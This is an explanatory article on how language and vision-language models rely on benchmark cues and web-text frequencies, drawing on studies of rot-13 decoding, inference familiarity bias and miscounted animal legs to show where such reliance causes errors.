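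Background knowledge can have a similar effect. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, models that weren't given the evidence they were supposed to read kept 64 to 89 percent of their advantage over chance. The questions contained no detectable cues, so the models had probably already learned many of the answers.

### Can use a cue, or does use it

All the experiments that delete the question or the nouns test what a model does with a damaged item. A model that can guess from the options may have no reason to guess when it can read the question. Suppose that it understands a fraction *u* of the questions and answers those correctly, and that on the others it uses the options and is right a fraction *a* of the time. Its score is then

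*u* + (1 − *u*)*a*

Without cues, *a* would be 0.25 on four-option questions, so cues raise the score by (1 − *u*)(*a* − 0.25). If *a* is GPT-5's 55.7 percent on ARC, cues add 1.5 points for a model that understands 95 percent of the questions (*u* = 0.95) and 15 points for one that understands half. Cues should therefore inflate the scores of weak models most, even if strong models are better at using them.

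Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, found this pattern without removing the questions. They took five questions about the same passage, put all 20 options in one list, and had models match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answer can still find it, but one that relied on eliminating three weak alternatives must now also rule out options written for the other questions. Even if the right answers share a telltale style, such as being longer, that only narrows the list to five candidates.

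On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5 to 92.3 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4 to 46.7. On GPQA, a harder science test, Gemini lost 7.5 points, which fits the idea that guessing matters more where a model knows less. The length of the list of options did not cause the drop, because every model did at least as well as on the ordinary QuALITY test when the list was filled with right answers to questions about other passages. But these figures don't measure artifacts alone, because ruling out an option known to be false is also legitimate. The models also had to answer with little or no reasoning.

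Removing the options has a larger effect. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered one day's news questions correctly 86.9 percent of the time with options and about 70 percent without. The gap was 22 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the ranking of the chatbots did not change. Some of the gap must exist because recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

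The formula assumes that a model never relies on a cue when it understands the item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new items allow a partial check, because the models also answered them with all the words in place. The models scored between 98.2 and 100 percent on the items in MultiNLI's style and between 93.2 and 98.0 percent on those without its cues. No model lost more than 5 points, and with about 150 items of each kind, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The models evidently did not need the cues that had helped them when the nouns were missing. However, this comparison only removes a cue. A model that does not need a cue may still follow one that points to the wrong answer, as GPT-4 did on about a quarter of the HANS pairs with an unbroken run of words.

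## Language model errors that follow the frequencies of web text

A language model can make errors even when the prompt, the fine-tuning data and the test contain no misleading cue, because the web corpus is itself a dataset, and next-word prediction trains the model to match its frequencies. Matching them helps the model predict ordinary text, but it can cause errors when the right answer to a task is an unlikely string of words.

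### Why a common answer can displace the right one

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is how likely the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. P(input | output) measures how well the input fits that output. Decoding a cipher has only one right answer, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other output, and it should not matter how common the answer is. But a model's estimate of P(input | output) is usually above zero for wrong outputs, so the model can produce a wrong answer when it is more common in text than the right one.

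The rot-13 cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. When McCoy and colleagues encoded the question "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of that sentence, and the model confuses the two encoded words 1 percent of the time, the odds in favour of "own" are 1,000 × 0.01/0.99, or about 10 to 1, even though the cipher text decodes to "owl". If the model confused them only once in 100,000 times, the odds would be about 100 to 1 in favour of "owl".

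McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models calculate the two quantities separately, only that their errors should look as if they did.

### Ciphers, word order and counting

To test this, McCoy and colleagues used 100 sentences from a news site as likely answers. They replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, then shuffled the results to produce unlikely answers. For acronyms, they compared common words with rare ones. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

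| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing the order of words | 97 | 53 |
| Translating from Pig Latin into English | 83 | 28 |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
| Forming a word from the first letters of other words | 76 | 67 |

Encoding and decoding are the same operation in rot-13, because it shifts each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 was right 51 percent of the time when decoding into English but only 21 percent when encoding into cipher text.

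When messages were encoded by shifting each letter ten places, a shift that is rare online, GPT-4's answers often had nothing to do with the message. One answer was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Bayes' rule predicts this for a model that can extract little information from the input, because its answer then depends mostly on P(output).

Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 sorted 80 percent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. It sorted 82 percent of number lists correctly into ascending order and 80 percent into descending order, which are mentioned about equally often.

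A larger corpus could reduce this gap by providing more examples of the rare task. It would not change how much more common "own" is than "owl" at the end of that sentence, so it could correct that error only by making the model better at decoding.

McCoy and colleagues also had the models count lists of 1 to 100 letters or words. GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered "30" for a list of 29. Its accuracy at counting words had a correlation of 0.84 with how common the right number is in web text and 0.70 with the number's size. To separate the two effects, they compared pairs of nearby numbers in which one was at least twice as common as the other. The models were much more accurate on the more common number. Writers presumably favour round numbers whether or not things come in round quantities, so this error follows a pattern that exists in the dataset but not in the world.

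### Larger models and reasoning

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on almost every task, but both were more accurate when the answer was likely. Step-by-step prompting improved their decoding but did not remove the gap between likely and unlikely answers. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of corpus size, because OpenAI has not published what either model was trained on.

A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. The model decoded 92 percent of the most likely sentences and 47 percent of the least likely ones. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

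Reasoning helped more with rare tasks. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for first letters, though it needed far more reasoning for the second letters. The gap between common and rare tasks returned on a harder sorting task, in which every word began with "i" and the model did better in alphabetical order than in reverse order.

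The follow-up suggests, as one explanation, that a model also writes its reasoning by predicting likely text, so the same bias toward likely text can affect each step. It proposes adding components that don't use probabilities, such as one that runs code. A program that shifts letters will return "owl" however rare the word is. The follow-up dates from 2024, so its figures do not show how often current models make these mistakes.

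### Conclusions that sound familiar

Frequencies can also affect a model's judgement of whether one sentence follows from another. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) paired premises such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" with conclusions such as "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, as in "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the conclusion usually no longer followed. Separately, they asked each model whether the conclusion was true.

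A model was about twice as likely to predict wrongly that the conclusion followed from the random premise if it had labeled the conclusion true. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. In a manual check, the conclusion still followed in 9.6 percent of the altered pairs, but this would inflate the ratio only if those pairs were concentrated among the conclusions the model had labeled true.

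McKenna and colleagues then changed the names in the original pairs and kept the verbs. "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any other exporter and product. The table gives the percentage of valid inferences that each model accepted.

| Names in both sentences | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
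| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Random rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Random common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

The oddness of some of the new sentences may alone have lowered the scores, but it would not obviously explain why common names lowered them more than rare ones did in all three models. McKenna and colleagues conclude that names help a model retrieve information from its training data, and that new inferences about a name are harder for the model when that data contains a lot about it.

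This bias can make a test score misleading. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on items where familiarity favored the right answer and 10.8 on items where it favored the wrong one. The gap was smaller for PaLM on RTE, an older inference dataset, where its score fell from 87.1 to 83.4.

When placeholders replaced names, the models were also 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept an invalid inference if the premise's verb was rarer than the conclusion's. Relative frequency can be a useful cue when the verbs are related, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones and "she sprinted" does imply "she ran", but it isn't evidence that one unrelated verb implies another.

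LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so both biases must have come from the pretraining text. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) also attributes the familiarity bias to pretraining. It compares the bias with that of hypothesis-only classifiers, whose success it attributes to artifacts in labelled training data. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference in McKenna and colleagues' tests.

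### Sentence structure and subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models associate a sentence's grammar with its topic. In their example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar grammatical pattern.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned three OLMo 2 models on facts drawn from Wikipedia, giving each kind of fact, such as a country or a genre, its own sentence structure. The models completed 92 to 94 percent of the facts when the structure matched, but only 40 to 51 percent when it came from another kind of fact. When the structure matched but words were replaced with their opposites, accuracy was still 90 to 93 percent. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, depended on structure at least as much as the smallest, with one billion.

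Random words did break the link, however, and accuracy fell to between 13 and 24 percent, so the Paris example is not typical of this experiment. The researchers had also worded every sentence neutrally, with phrases like "has an association with", to remove hints about the subject. The structure was therefore one of the few clues to the requested fact, so it is not surprising that the models used it.

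Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in existing models. When they replaced words with synonyms in a sentiment classification task, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69 percent with templates they classed as familiar and 36 percent with the others. But they classed a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its original wording. A model that fails on a template once will probably fail again after a small change, whatever the reason, so some gap between the two groups was almost inevitable.

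The templates also came from a fine-tuning collection, not web text. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o speculative because they could not confirm that the model was trained on that collection, and they tested no reasoning models. Their study shows that models can learn such links, but it is weak evidence that web pretraining creates them.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in newer models. Their representations can place a sentence closer to one that shares its words than to a paraphrase. This effect concerns shared words rather than their frequencies.

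### Counting a fifth leg

Models can also answer from what they expect rather than from what is in a picture. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to each of 91 animals and asked five models to count the legs. They made similar changes to logos, flags and game boards, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo.

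All five models answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly. They were right 2.1 percent of the time on the animals with an extra leg. Their average accuracy across all seven kinds of picture was 17.05 percent, and 75.7 percent of their answers were the expected ones. That average overstates the models' ability, because the questions about one kind, optical illusions, were yes/no, and the models did no better than guessing on them.

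Vo and colleagues examined a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to find out whether the models could detect the extra leg. A simple classifier trained on the output of its vision network distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3 percent accuracy. The complete model was right 49.7 percent of the time and answered "four" for almost every picture. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the vision network detects. But the five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing, and the classifier may have detected traces of that editing rather than the extra leg.

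Web frequencies cannot explain all the errors. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which a single cell broke the pattern of the others. They had invented the patterns, so the models could not have learned them from the web, yet 43 percent of the answers matched the surrounding cells. Some errors also come from poor counting. When the researchers showed OpenAI's o4-mini examples of animals with normal and extra legs and told it that the number was unusual, the share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97 to 13 percent, but still only 8.3 percent of answers were correct.

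Larger models did not reliably do better. Among open models, Pixtral gave the expected answer 59 percent of the time at 12 billion parameters and 72 percent at 124 billion, and Qwen2.5-VL showed a similar rise. GPT-5, which is newer, averaged 30.7 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was 84.7 percent on chessboards with a missing or replaced piece, but only 4.8 percent on counting extra legs.

Longer reasoning improved accuracy to about 40 percent on some of the questions, but accuracy fell as the reasoning grew longer still. Models may reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the extra reasoning did harm.

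Tools for cropping and enlarging pictures raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23.2 to 25.1 percent, partly because the model used them on just 30 percent of the questions. When it used them, it answered 52 percent of questions correctly overall but 8 percent of those about animals.

Training aimed at the task helped more. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to point at objects, scored 74.4 percent on counting legs. This fits the earlier evidence from Molmo, whose developers had collected counting data and whose two models scored 46 and 49 percent on the legs.

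*Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) found the same problem with other edited pictures in models from 2025. GPT-5 answered 93.2 percent of counting questions correctly on the original pictures but 15.1 percent on the altered ones, where 84.5 percent of its answers gave the count usually expected. On the altered pictures, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 19.5 percent, and Qwen3-VL scored 14.8 percent with 8 billion parameters and 13.0 percent with 32 billion.

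The effect of expectations also varied by subject. On industrial pictures, GPT-5 answered correctly for 85.1 percent of the altered versions but only 72.6 percent of the originals.

### When relying on frequencies is sound

Relying on frequencies is often the best policy when the evidence is weak. McCoy and colleagues note that it lets models correct typing errors and that people do the same. In earlier experiments, readers often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle.

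A model that answers "four" for a dog with an apparent fifth leg may be following the same policy. Suppose that one dog photograph in a million shows five legs. Suppose also that a model detects five legs in 95 percent of those photographs and, by mistake, in 1 percent of ordinary ones, perhaps because of a tail or a second dog. When it detects five legs, the odds that there really are five depend on where the photograph came from:

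a random photograph from the web: (1/1,000,000) × 0.95/0.01 ≈ 1 to 10,500

a test in which half the dogs have five legs: 1 × 0.95/0.01 = 95 to 1

The best answer is "four" for the web photograph and "five" for the test picture, even though the model has detected the same thing in both. The expectation of four legs reflects a real pattern in the world, as does the association between polar bears and snow, so a larger or more representative corpus would not remove it.

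Relying on what is usual becomes an error when the cases come from a source with different frequencies or when the picture is clear enough to settle the question. A person who asks how many legs a dog has may be asking because the number looks wrong. An inspector is looking for faulty products, which a model would take for normal ones if it relied on how rare faults are. In both situations, the model needs either to give less weight to what is usual or to examine the picture more accurately. Vo and colleagues found that telling models to answer only from what was visible raised their average accuracy by less than 2 points.

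The number of web pages that repeat a claim may be evidence that it is true, but not that it follows from a company's rulebook, which depends only on what the rulebook says. McKenna and colleagues warn that a model asked about the rulebook may answer with information from other text in its pretraining data, and the person asking may have no way to notice without reading the rulebook.
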